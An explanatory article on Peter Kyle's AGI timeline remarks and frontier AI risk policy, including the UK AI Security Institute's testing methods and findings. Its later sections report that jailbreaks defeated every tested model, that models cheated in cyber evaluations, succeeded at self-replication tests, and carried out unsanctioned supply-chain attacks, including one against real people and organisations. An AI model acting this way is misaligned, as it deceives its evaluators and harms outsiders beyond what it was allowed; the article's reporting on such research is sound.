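# Peter Kyle's public statements on AGI timelines and frontier AI risk

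## Peter Kyle's post and the AI policy he was responsible for

Peter Kyle is a British Labour politician who was Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology from 5 July 2024 to 5 September 2025, and was in charge of British policy on advanced AI. While in that post, he suggested that artificial general intelligence, a form of AI that would match people at most intellectual work, might be close by the end of the parliament, which can run until July 2029. He also told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that losing control of such a system would be catastrophic. At the same time, he presented AI as the country's route to growth. He left the department without having introduced the law his party had promised on the most powerful models.

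Kyle has been the MP for Hove since 2015 and took on the technology brief in opposition in September 2023. His doctorate is in community development and he came to politics from aid work and charities, so his forecast is not a specialist's. The Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) records that, at his first appearance before a select committee, he told the peers that some of them had a lot more experience than he did in many of the areas under discussion. But he had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other developers in Washington as a shadow minister, and in office he had access to a government department's officials and classified briefings.

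### What the department controlled

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023, about 17 months before Kyle arrived. Its brief included space, broadband and 5G, life sciences, university research, quantum computing, AI and social media. Kyle added the Government Digital Service, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI, which work on the state's own digital services. The department also included the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

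Kyle therefore had two jobs that can conflict. He was supposed to spread AI through the public sector. On the day he spoke to the peers, his department began a trial of a government chatbot with 15,000 businesses, and it was already testing Microsoft's Copilot assistant with about 18,000 civil servants. He was also supposed to find out whether the most powerful models were dangerous.

Some AI policy was outside Kyle's control. The Home Office handled visas for AI specialists. Industry regulators, whom Kyle had told to assess what AI would do to their sectors, kept responsibility for the rules on how those sectors use AI. The Treasury controlled funding, and Kyle complained to the peers that he had inherited £1.3 billion of technology projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, that the Treasury had never allocated any money for.

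### AGI, frontier AI and the weight of a minister's forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AlphaGo, the program from the London company DeepMind that beat the world champion at the board game Go, was not general because it could do nothing else. ChatGPT can draft a letter, write a computer program and explain a tax form, which is why its release in November 2022 made general intelligence seem less remote. There is no agreed test for AGI, so two people can watch the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. A forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain year is hard to score unless the forecaster has first said what would count as AGI.

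Frontier AI is easier to define than AGI. It means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. Some model is always the most capable, so frontier AI exists by definition, whereas AGI is a level of capability that a frontier model might or might not reach.

The term became common in 2023 as part of an argument about regulation, which Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, set out. The strongest models need enormous computing power to train: by their calculation the amount behind the most capable models grew by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024. Few companies can pay for that. A government could therefore write rules for those few and leave everyone else alone. Critics replied that such rules would concentrate power and chase speculative risks. (Anderljung was also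 the lead author of a 2023 paper that made the case for frontier regulation, so the history is not a neutral party here, though its account of events is careful.)

A science secretary's views on AGI matter partly because of the money involved. The government was spending more than £20 billion a year on research and development, and the October 2024 budget had raised DSIT's share by 8.5% in real terms. Kyle was planning ten-year research budgets in some fields and a national data library that he expected to take more than one parliament. If AGI arrived by 2029, some of those programmes would still be unfinished.

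Legislation is slower still. Ritchie and his co-authors estimated that by the time Britain passed a bill on frontier models, the technology would probably have advanced at least as much again as it did between OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and its o3 model of 2025. A minister who expects AGI within the parliament therefore has to legislate early or accept that the rules will come after AGI.

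Kyle's action on cybersecurity is a direct example of a belief turning into policy. He told the peers that he had a classified briefing on the country's cyber defences on his first day in office. Within a couple of days he had asked for an extra bill on cybersecurity, and he got a place for it in the government's programme. A minister who took an AGI forecast equally seriously could also ask for an extra bill.

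### Bletchley, the institute and voluntary testing

Kyle took over an AI policy that had taken shape over a few months in 2023. In May of that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. All three also signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak held the summit that November at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley Declaration, whose 29 signatories included the United States, China and the European Union, named frontier AI as a particular source of risk in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Governments and developers also agreed to work together to test models.

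The testing body had begun as something rather different. Earlier in 2023 Sunak's government had put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce whose purpose was to give Britain its own AI capabilities and to encourage adoption. In June the government turned it towards safety under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned publicly against a race to AGI. At the time of the summit it became the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind, with a mandate "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. (In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute.)

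Sunak argued that the institute was needed because only the companies building frontier models were testing them, and they should not be "marking their own homework". He declined to make outside testing compulsory, saying the government could not yet write sensible law for a technology it did not fully understand. Kyle, then in opposition, called him an "inaction man" and demanded binding requirements.

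A test of a frontier model before its release goes roughly like this:

1. The company agrees to let the institute in. Access can mean the same interface that customers will use, or something deeper, such as a version without some of its safeguards.
2. The testers decide which dangers to look for and write tasks for each. For weapons risk these might be hard questions in chemistry and biology, and for cyber risk, practice systems to break into. They may also give the model longer jobs to see how much it can do without help.
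3. They attack the safeguards. A "jailbreak" is a way of wording a request so that a model which ought to refuse it complies.
4. They score the results, usually against people of a known level of skill or against earlier models.
5. They give their findings to the company, which decides what to do about them.

In May 2024, two months before Kyle took office, the institute published its first technical results. Several models showed expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. They could solve hacking exercises set at secondary-school level but struggled with university-level ones, and basic jailbreaks worked on every model tested. The results gave the government useful information that it would not have got from the companies' press releases. But they set only a lower bound on the models' abilities, since a model that fails a task may succeed with better instructions. The first international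 scientific report on AI safety, a product of the Bletchley summit, concluded the same month that such tests could not by themselves assure safety.

The arrangement worked better than many people expected. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have predicted that a government testing body would go badly wrong, but found one that "moves as quickly as a tech startup". Because Anthropic was among the companies being tested, his praise is good evidence that the institute was quick and competent, but weaker evidence that it was strict.

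The institute could not compel companies to cooperate. No British law required them to hand over a model, or to do so early enough for the results to matter. The institute also had no legal power to demand deeper access, order a fix or delay a release. At a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI made a second set of promises, which left them to write their own safety frameworks. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act of 2024 put legal duties on the makers of the largest models, initially those whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

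Kyle knew about the gap and told the peers how he planned to narrow it. Legislation would create "a compulsion for pre-release of the models for testing" and move the institute out of his department to arm's length, to give it some independence. Lord Strasburger then asked whether the institute would have "teeth to step in" if it found a model unsafe. Kyle replied that the dangers had to be taken very seriously, and spoke of the institute's statutory footing, the regulators and work with other countries. He did not mention a power to stop a release. So even the law he was describing in November 2024 would have required only the first step of the process above and, at least as he explained it, left the last step to the company.

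### Fourteen months in office

The dates of Kyle's statements matter because the politics around them shifted quickly. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and told officials to review his predecessor's order on AI safety.

- **July 2024.** Keir Starmer wins the general election and appoints Kyle on 5 July. Later that month Kyle asks Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had led the preparations for Bletchley, to write a plan for AI.
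- **November 2024.** Kyle gives his evidence to the Lords committee.
- **January 2025.** The government publishes Clifford's work as the AI Opportunities Action Plan and accepts almost all of its 50 recommendations.
- **February 2025.** Kyle speaks at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and defence officials.
- **June 2025.** He speaks at London Tech Week, a gathering of the technology industry.
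- **September 2025.** The month brings a speech at Mansion House, in the City of London, and the end of his time at DSIT. On 5 September Starmer reshuffles his cabinet after the resignation of his deputy, Angela Rayner. Kyle becomes business and trade secretary, a move that Times Higher Education's *Kyle promoted to business secretary as skills ‘moved out of DfE’* (2025) described as a promotion, and Liz Kendall takes over at DSIT.

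Kyle ran the business department for ten months, until Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, and has been a backbench MP since. Kyle said that he was stepping down, according to le Duc (2026) in *Hove MP leaves cabinet as Burnham becomes Prime Minister*, but PoliticsHome's *Burnham Sacks Starmer Loyalists From Cabinet* (2026) listed him among the close allies of Starmer who lost their jobs, and a sacking seems more likely. Burnham also broke up DSIT, which Kyle had run as science secretary. He moved science and innovation into an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds, most digital policy into the culture department and, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute into the Cabinet Office. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the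 break-up a mistake, partly because DSIT had been able to consider AI together with related technologies. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet. In September 2026, Narayan (2026) wrote to a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which falls well short of proposing a bill. Two months later, Burnham read MPs a letter from the institute about companies using AI to build their next models, in a session transcribed by Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. It is uncertain whether Kyle has said anything about AGI since leaving DSIT. Le Duc's report of his departure includes nothing from him on the subject, and both his forecast and his Munich warning date from his time as science secretary.

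## What he said about when AGI might arrive

Kyle reportedly said in early 2025 that Britain would be "knocking on" AGI by the end of the parliament. Much of the remark's meaning depends on its exact wording, which is unconfirmed because no recording or original report has been found.

On 8 July 2025, the host of the podcast *Jimmy's Jobs of the Future* said that Kyle believes AGI might arrive by the end of this parliament. This is the closest available statement to a dated prediction, but it is the host's summary, and no quotation has surfaced from the episode in which Kyle himself puts a date on AGI. Still, a host has little reason to invent such a view for a guest, and other people soon attributed something similar to the government. In late July, Harry Law, a former Google DeepMind researcher, complained in the online magazine CapX that the government "says we may be four years from AGI"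 without acting like it (parts of his article are reproduced in *Taking AI seriously*, by the blogger akhaart, 2025). By February 2026 the claim had become firmer. According to The Spectator Australia's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026), Kyle "has predicted the advent" of AGI, now defined as models that outstrip humans in every area, before the 2029 election. The article does not quote him saying this.

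These accounts may all come from the same remark, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Kyle very likely said something of this kind, but it is quite uncertain how firmly he put it. It is fairest to hold him only to the weaker claim that AGI might be close, or might arrive, by 2029.

### What would make the forecast right

A parliament can last at most five years from its first meeting, so this one must end by 9 July 2029. That date is about four years and five months after February 2025, and four years and a day after the podcast, which fits the figure in Law's article. But the prime minister can call an election earlier. The previous parliament lasted about four years and five months, and if this one lasts as long, Kyle's deadline will fall in December 2028.

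"Knocking on" is harder to interpret. Someone knocking on a door has not gone in, so the natural reading is that AGI would be near but not yet there. The host's phrase, "might arrive", refers to AGI itself. Britain's role is also unclear. Kyle could have meant that British developers would be about to build AGI, or only that Britain, like everyone else, would be about to live with it.

| Reading | Right if, by July 2029 | Wrong if |
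|---|---|---|
| AGI is close, anywhere in the world | The best models match people at much intellectual work and are closing the remaining gaps | Large areas of ordinary professional work are still beyond them, or progress has stalled |
| AGI exists, anywhere in the world | Some developer has a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people | No developer has one, however near the best may be |
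| AGI is close in Britain | A British developer is at or near the front | Only foreign developers are near it |
| AGI exists and is British | A British developer has built it | Nobody has, or only a foreign developer has |

Kyle probably meant AGI built anywhere. The two British readings would have been unlikely to come true even in 2025. Only a few American and Chinese companies develop advanced AI, and as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out, it is not clear on what terms Britain will get access to what they build. According to The Spectator Australia, all of Britain's data centres together had a capacity of 1.8 gigawatts in 2025, while American companies were building single sites of 5 gigawatts. The same article quotes the Tony Blair Institute's advice that the country "cannot and should not try to compete" in training frontier models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London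 but an American owner, so if it built AGI, people would argue about whose it was.

Of the two remaining wordings, "exists" is a better forecast to score than "close", although people would still argue about the result because there is no agreed test for AGI. "Close" is so loose that a supporter could point to almost any impressive model in 2029 and say that Kyle had been right.

Kyle said "might", and he is not known to have given a probability. If there is no AGI in 2029, that would be a bad miss if he had an 80% chance in mind, but the expected result if he had 10% in mind. It is more useful to ask whether the chance was big enough in 2025 for a government to plan around, and other people's forecasts from the time help answer that.

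### Three months ahead and four years ahead

A few months before the "knocking on" remark, Kyle had stressed how little anyone could foresee about AI. In autumn 2024 he told Fraser, in *Peter Kyle*, an interview for The House magazine, that he had sat with the people creating frontier models and that none of them could tell him what their technology would be able to do "in three months' time". Speaking about jobs in PoliticsHome's *Tech Secretary Says He Will Take The Flak* (2025) that January, he said it was very hard to see "more than a year or 18 months out" which sectors or parts of the country AI would disrupt.

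The January statement doesn't contradict the forecast, because it is about whose jobs AI will change rather than what AI will be able to do. Whether a capable model changes someone's job also depends on many institutions. For example, the government recommended AI transcription tools to reduce doctors' paperwork, but NHS England then told GPs not to use them because they had not been tested enough. Someone could be sure that AGI would arrive in 2029 without knowing whether it would first affect accountants in Leeds or call centres in Sunderland.

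The remark about three months comes closer to a contradiction, because if developers can't see one quarter ahead, it is unclear how a minister could see eighteen. The best answer is that the broad trend in AI has been steadier than the individual steps. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, wrote in her 2026 essay *24 Months* that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year for over a decade. Over four and a half years, that rate multiplies the total by roughly 500 to 1,400. On that basis, somebody in early 2025 could reasonably have expected the models of 2029 to be far stronger without being able to say which new skills the next model would have, since developers find that out largely by training a model and testing it.

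The two statements are compatible, but together they imply a very wide margin of error on the date, in both directions. Someone who takes the autumn 2024 remark seriously should not be astonished if AGI arrives in 2027 or still hasn't arrived by 2040.

The remark does more to weaken the grounds for the forecast. Kyle is not known to have explained publicly why he expected AGI on this timescale, and conversations with developers are an obvious possible source. If those developers could not tell him about the next three months, their predictions about 2029 should carry less weight too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint about Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist who had come to think that AGI was probably imminent. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus wrote that Klein had not fully explained why, beyond citing one good experience with a research tool and what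 people in industry and government were saying. Kyle was better placed to judge than Klein, since his own department tested frontier models, and he may have had good reasons that he did not share publicly.

AGI probably also played little part in how Kyle pictured the end of the decade. In that January interview, he told PoliticsHome that by the next election people would be "much more aware of AI" and would get access to government more quickly, and he hoped they would notice that public services had become more efficient. These are modest changes to expect by 2029 if he thought machines might by then match people at most intellectual work.

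He was similarly restrained on 21 July 2025, thirteen days after the podcast, in an interview with the parenting site Mumsnet. One user expected AI to replace her at work within one or two years. Kyle replied that it would take "a few years, rather than 50" to start seeing quite big changes in the economy, and he did not mention AGI. He pointed out that 60% of today's jobs did not exist 50 years ago and gave social media influencing and event catering as examples of new ones. The precedent is less reassuring if AGI is near, because a system that can do most intellectual work could do most of the new intellectual jobs as well. (Event catering would be safer.)

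The simplest explanation is that Kyle considered AGI by 2029 a real possibility but not his main expectation. The government's plans fit this. Law thought a government that believed AGI was four years away would try to increase the country's computing power a hundredfold, but the target Kyle described to Mumsnet was a twentyfold increase by 2030. Kyle may instead have avoided the subject with general audiences.

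### Other forecasts from the time

Kyle's date was ordinary for the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI might be "better than almost all humans at almost everything" by 2027, in remarks quoted by AEI, an American think tank. He added that it could take longer, but probably not much longer, and that AI would eventually be better than all humans at everything. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote the same month that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but he gave no year. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a range of five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035.

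Kyle's estimate of four and a half years falls between Amodei's of about two and Hassabis's of five to ten. If "knocking on" means close, Kyle and Hassabis hardly disagree, because AGI could be near in 2029 and arrive in 2030.

Critics thought the companies had a commercial motive for predicting that AGI was near. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argued that the promise of imminent AGI was skewing policy debates, and that the firms constantly asserted it was "months or weeks away". The second claim overstates what the firms were saying, and the institute's own notes cite Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years. But the companies do have a commercial interest in short timelines, so a minister who repeats their dates should say what else he is relying on.

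Researchers outside the companies tended to give later dates. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said most experts and most "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) expected AGI in closer to 50 or 100 years than 5 or 10. It added that some well-known forecasters had been wrong about AGI before, and that stock prices did not reflect an expectation of AGI within five years. The point about past errors is fair, but the claim about experts goes too far. In the largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and her colleagues ran in late 2023, respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That was 22 years away in early 2025, which is nearer to 10 than to 50. They also gave a 10% chance to 2027, which implied a chance of more than one in ten by the end of the parliament,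 and for a more demanding standard than AGI. A 10% chance of something this important is enough for a government to plan for, so it was reasonable for a science secretary to say that AGI "might" arrive by then, though not that it "will".

People in Westminster continued to cite the later dates for some time. On 3 February 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Ranger told the Lords that most experts predicted AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Four days later, The Spectator Australia reported that the frontier companies expected it within two years.

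### Ministers after Kyle, and AI in late 2026

Kyle's successors did not repeat his date. Asked in January 2026 about safety mechanisms for AGI, the AI minister, Narayan, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". This is close to the weak version of what Kyle said, without the part that could turn out to be wrong. Later that year, when a Commons committee asked how the country's approach to AI ought to change over the parliament, Narayan preferred "a diagnosis of the present" to a forecast, according to UK Parliament's transcript. Kendall did name a period, writing that the next 24 months would shape AI and Britain's place in the world, but her claim does not depend on AI reaching a particular level of capability in that time.

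In late 2026 the language became more urgent again, though AGI was no longer the main term. Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI was near a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). In one respect this is bolder than Kyle's forecast, because frontier AI research is among the harder kinds of intellectual work, and a system that could do all of it unaided would be a long way towards AGI. Kendall (2026) was more guarded in *Prepare or decline*, an essay she published the same day. She wrote that AI's path is uncertain, although some experts believe in self-improving systems and superintelligence.

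Evidence on AI capability has increasingly supported Kyle's view since he left the department. According to *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* (2026), models now surpass PhD-level intelligence and some of their capabilities are doubling every four months. They also work alone for much longer. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan told Parliament in September 2026 about incidents in which agents had worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement and had decided for themselves how to do the task.

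Narayan's statement also included the most useful number for judging the forecast. The AI Security Institute measures how long a cyber task can be before frontier models stop finishing it reliably. Since late 2024 that length had doubled every five months, and most of the newest models were well above that trend. That rate is about fivefold growth a year. It allows six more doublings between December 2026 and July 2029, which would take models from one-hour tasks to tasks of roughly 70 hours. Cyber tasks are only one kind of intellectual work, and they are easier to practise and score than most. But if models improve at other kinds even half as fast, AGI will at least be close by Kyle's deadline, and it could well have arrived.

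## How he described the dangers of frontier AI

In his 2024 committee appearances, Kyle called the dangers of AI serious but said little about what they were. Lord Strasburger asked him that November how seriously he took Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, who had spoken in the Lords about humanity losing control of AI. According to the transcript of the Lords Science and Technology Committee, Kyle congratulated Hinton on his prize and said AI's generality and exponentially growing power were reasons for concern, but that there was "nothing inevitable" about how it would develop. He did not say whether he thought Hinton was right.

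A month later he told MPs that nobody who understood the "potency" of the coming models could go on television and defend leaving them to a voluntary code. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), he mentioned only "some quite specific challenges" that the technology would pose. He was much bolder about the remedy, saying that with testing before release "all the issues you can imagine are taken care of". That claim was far too strong, because the institute had easily jailbroken every model it tested that May.

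### Present harms, weapons and cyber-attacks

Kyle first set out the dangers in detail on 14 February 2025, in a speech that the government published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He started with harms that people were already using AI to cause. He said state-sponsored hackers were using it to write malicious code and find weak points in computer systems, and criminals were using deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio of real people. He gave the example of a video call the year before in which fraudsters mimicked bank officials and stole $25 million.

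The sum and the date match a fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm whose Hong Kong office paid out about $25 million in early 2024. If Kyle meant that case, he got a detail wrong, because the fraudsters imitated Arup's own finance chief and other colleagues. He also mentioned people who had used AI to help plan violence, but gave no example. He said the Internet Watch Foundation's reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material had risen fourfold in a year. These are all misuses of AI, and they are the best-supported dangers in the speech because they had already happened.

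He then turned to chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, citing the institute's own tests. He said that in 2024 AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. This claim goes back to the technical results of May 2024, which appear in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. The institute put more than 600 questions to several leading models and found that some did about as well as people with PhD-level training. Experts had written the questions and kept them private, so the models could not simply have memorised the answers.

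Kyle reported that result accurately, but the questions measured knowledge, which is only part of what making a weapon requires. It also takes materials, equipment and the practical skill to work out why an experiment has failed, and a written test covers little of that.

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summed up two years of testing and found that models were rapidly overtaking expert baselines, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. According to the technology site Hyperight, the report also found that models' help with troubleshooting laboratory experiments was 90% more effective than that of human experts. Troubleshooting is much closer to the practical skill that the 2024 questions left out, so Kyle's warning about weapons has better support now than when he gave it.

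By October 2026 the institute was also testing whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will protect people less. In separate work on openly available protein models, the institute found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data works as a safeguard, but further training by whoever downloads the model might undo it.

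On cyber-attacks, Kyle described a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security, although the institute had been testing models for only about 15 of those months. The trend has continued. In May 2024, models struggled with university-level hacking exercises, but in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

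### Safeguards that failed in every model

Kyle said in the speech that the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests were not sufficient. He said every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks that evade them.

This finding also dates from May 2024. A model counts as vulnerable if any method gets past its safeguards, even if it refuses nearly all harmful requests from ordinary users. The finding therefore shows that a skilled and determined person can get past the safeguards, but not that anyone can do so quickly.

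The institute's later work supports both parts of that reading. In its trends report, the AI Security Institute still found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But its experts needed longer to find them for some models and some kinds of request, and Hyperight reports that the time rose from minutes to hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described "huge strides". That seems generous, since a few hours of expert work would not deter a hostile state. In February 2026 the institute also published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours of human effort offer less protection than they seemed to.

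Kyle was less careful in a broadcast interview about the announcement than in his speech, which more accurately described what the institute had found. In the interview, which appeared in a report credited to Brooksl, he said that the institute and the companies were making sure potential dangers "are mitigated before those models are released". If the safeguards on every model could fail, the companies had only partly mitigated those dangers.

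Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model a few weeks before. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines, so its developer cannot later repair its safeguards or withdraw it. Kyle's instruction was sensible and has become more important since. In 2026 the institute found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So if a closed model has a dangerous skill, the government may have about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar one.

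Kyle said that Britain could not discuss the results of this testing publicly but would share them with allies. The institute has since published some of them, including a joint assessment with its American counterpart of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber capabilities.

### From agents to loss of control

Near the end of the speech, Kyle turned from people who misuse AI to AI that does harm by itself. He said the world was seeing "glimmers" of agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human instruction. Citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, he said that without people directing such systems, the risks might come "from the models themselves". People remember the speech for his warning that losing oversight and control of advanced AI, and of AGI in particular, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

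Kyle's source was a serious report, though Britain had commissioned it and the institute hosted its secretariat. He had explained this two weeks earlier in a letter sending the report to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and another pioneer of neural networks, led the report's panel of about 100 experts from many countries. They broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not cause a loss of control. They disagreed widely about the next several years, with some calling a loss of control implausible and others likely. Kyle's wording, that "we must consider the possibility", fairly reflects that disagreement.

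The sentence about catastrophe was Kyle's own. It described how bad the outcome would be, but not how likely it was or how it might happen. He also gave no date in Munich, though he had reportedly suggested that AGI might be close by 2029, which would make the warning urgent.

Kyle also gave no measurements of the risk of losing control of AI. Earlier in the speech he listed human control among the institute's research subjects, alongside weapons and cyber-attacks, and said "our research shows that those risks are clear". But the findings that followed were about scientific knowledge and weak safeguards. On agents, he said only that he expected new risks to emerge. Losing control was therefore a reasonable worry, but his evidence for it was not as clear as his evidence for misuse.

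"At all costs" is hard to take literally. A government that meant those words would be ready to stop a company from building or releasing a system it might not be able to control. A few lines later, Kyle assured his audience that the institute's testing was not "a barrier to market access" or a "blocker to innovation".

The institute has since collected much more direct evidence:

- **Copying themselves.** Hyperight reported that two leading models succeeded 60% of the time in the institute's tests of self-replication, which cover the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers.
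- **Cheating.** In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.
- **Attacks nobody asked for.** In simulations that September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, in order to get at them.)
- **A real incident.** During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October the institute published an investigation into why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack.

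The real incident matters most because it happened to the people whose job is to test models safely. It falls well short of what Kyle described, since the institute could find out what the agents had done and respond. But in February 2025 a sceptic could have said that no AI system had ever departed from its instructions in a way that affected outsiders, and that is no longer true.

### Why he renamed the institute

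Kyle announced in the speech that "Security" was replacing "Safety" in the institute's name. He gave several reasons for the change over the next ten days, and they are not entirely consistent.

In the broadcast interview, Kyle presented the name change as a matter of candour. He said he wanted "to be honest with the public" about work on the chemical, biological and radiological capabilities of new models, and that he was doing so "for the first time". The claim is odd, because the institute had published its chemical and biological results on its website nine months earlier. In Munich, he said the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, he said it better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on".

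The same day, Kyle wrote to Onwurah with a similar account, saying that bias and freedom of speech were outside the institute's focus. He told her that his department dealt with such issues through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely and responsibly.

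He described the remit differently to different audiences. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, came out on the day of the speech but differs from it in an important way.

| Subject | Munich speech, 14 February | Press release, 14 February | Letter and written statement, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks | Inside the remit | Inside | Inside |
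| Crime, including child sexual abuse images | Inside, with a new team | Inside, with a new team | Inside, with a new team |
| AI that escapes human control | Inside, as a research subject | Absent | Raised as a risk of the future |
| AGI | Losing control of it "would be catastrophic" | Absent | Absent |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Outside | Outside | Outside, with other DSIT programmes covering bias |

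In the letter and the statement, Kyle repeated his Munich passage on the International AI Safety Report almost word for word but left out the sentences about AGI and catastrophe that had followed it. It is unclear why. He may have thought those sentences suited a speech better than a formal document, or officials may have preferred to keep AGI out of the parliamentary record. Anyone who followed the renaming only through Parliament would not have known that he had used the word "catastrophic".

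The claim about what the team had "always" done is doubtful too. The institute's testing had centred on weapons and cyber-attacks, but at its launch in November 2023, Sunak's government promised that the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control. When the chair of the Lords committee raised biased algorithms in November 2024, Kyle named the institute among the resources that could help his department design its systems safely.

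American politics probably influenced the emphasis. Kyle's statement that a group of scientists was not looking into freedom of speech suggests he expected someone to suspect that it was. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told the Paris AI summit three days earlier that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and he attacked European governments over free speech in Munich on the same day that Kyle spoke. Kyle did not mention any of this as a reason.

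### The Paris declaration

On 11 February, at the end of that Paris summit, Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that about 60 countries, including China, had accepted. Explaining the decision in the same broadcast interview, Kyle said that Britain had signed most of what was on offer in Paris, but that he was "very concerned" about national security issues in the most advanced AI and that the main declaration had not dealt with them.

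The description of the declaration is fair. It concentrated on access, sustainability and the effects of AI on work, and covered dangerous capabilities much less than the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 did. The explanation is weaker as a reason for refusing to sign. Countries regularly sign declarations that leave out something they care about, and Britain could have signed this one and still pressed for a security agreement elsewhere. Kyle did not point to anything in the text that was against British interests. His concern about security was clearly genuine, given what he announced that week, but it does not fully explain the refusal, and a wish to stay close to Washington was plausibly another reason.

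### Defence ties and the meaning of "security"

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence. She argued that this would threaten national security, because frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive data the models were trained on. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to these systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

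Part of this criticism is misplaced. Kyle said the laboratory would help assess whether frontier models had scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon is different from installing it in a defence system, and the government needs defence scientists for such tests because they know what a real weapons programme requires.

The point about independence is much stronger. The government announced the institute's new name in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic to explore how Claude models could improve public services. It was therefore courting Anthropic as a supplier while its own institute was testing Anthropic's models. The arm's-length status that Kyle had planned for the institute would have addressed some of this concern, but it depended on the bill he never introduced. However, the institute has been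 willing to publish bad news, and its investigation of Mythos 5 concerned an Anthropic model.

Another objection is that "security" is narrower than "safety". Security ordinarily means protection against enemies, and an AI system could escape human control without an enemy causing it. The press release partly supports this objection. In it, Kyle talked about protecting people from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions", and nobody mentioned AI acting by itself.

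The objection was wrong, though, as a prediction about loss of control. In Munich, Kyle named human control as a research subject and devoted the last part of his warning to it. The institute's work followed the speech rather than the press release. Less than a month later, it described its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". In May it published a research agenda with three priorities, one of which was alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and control, according to techUK (2025). By February 2026 a project it runs had chosen 60 pieces of alignment research to support, with total funding of £27 million. That March, Narayan told Parliament that the institute was studying both models' ability to evade human control and their tendency to misbehave.

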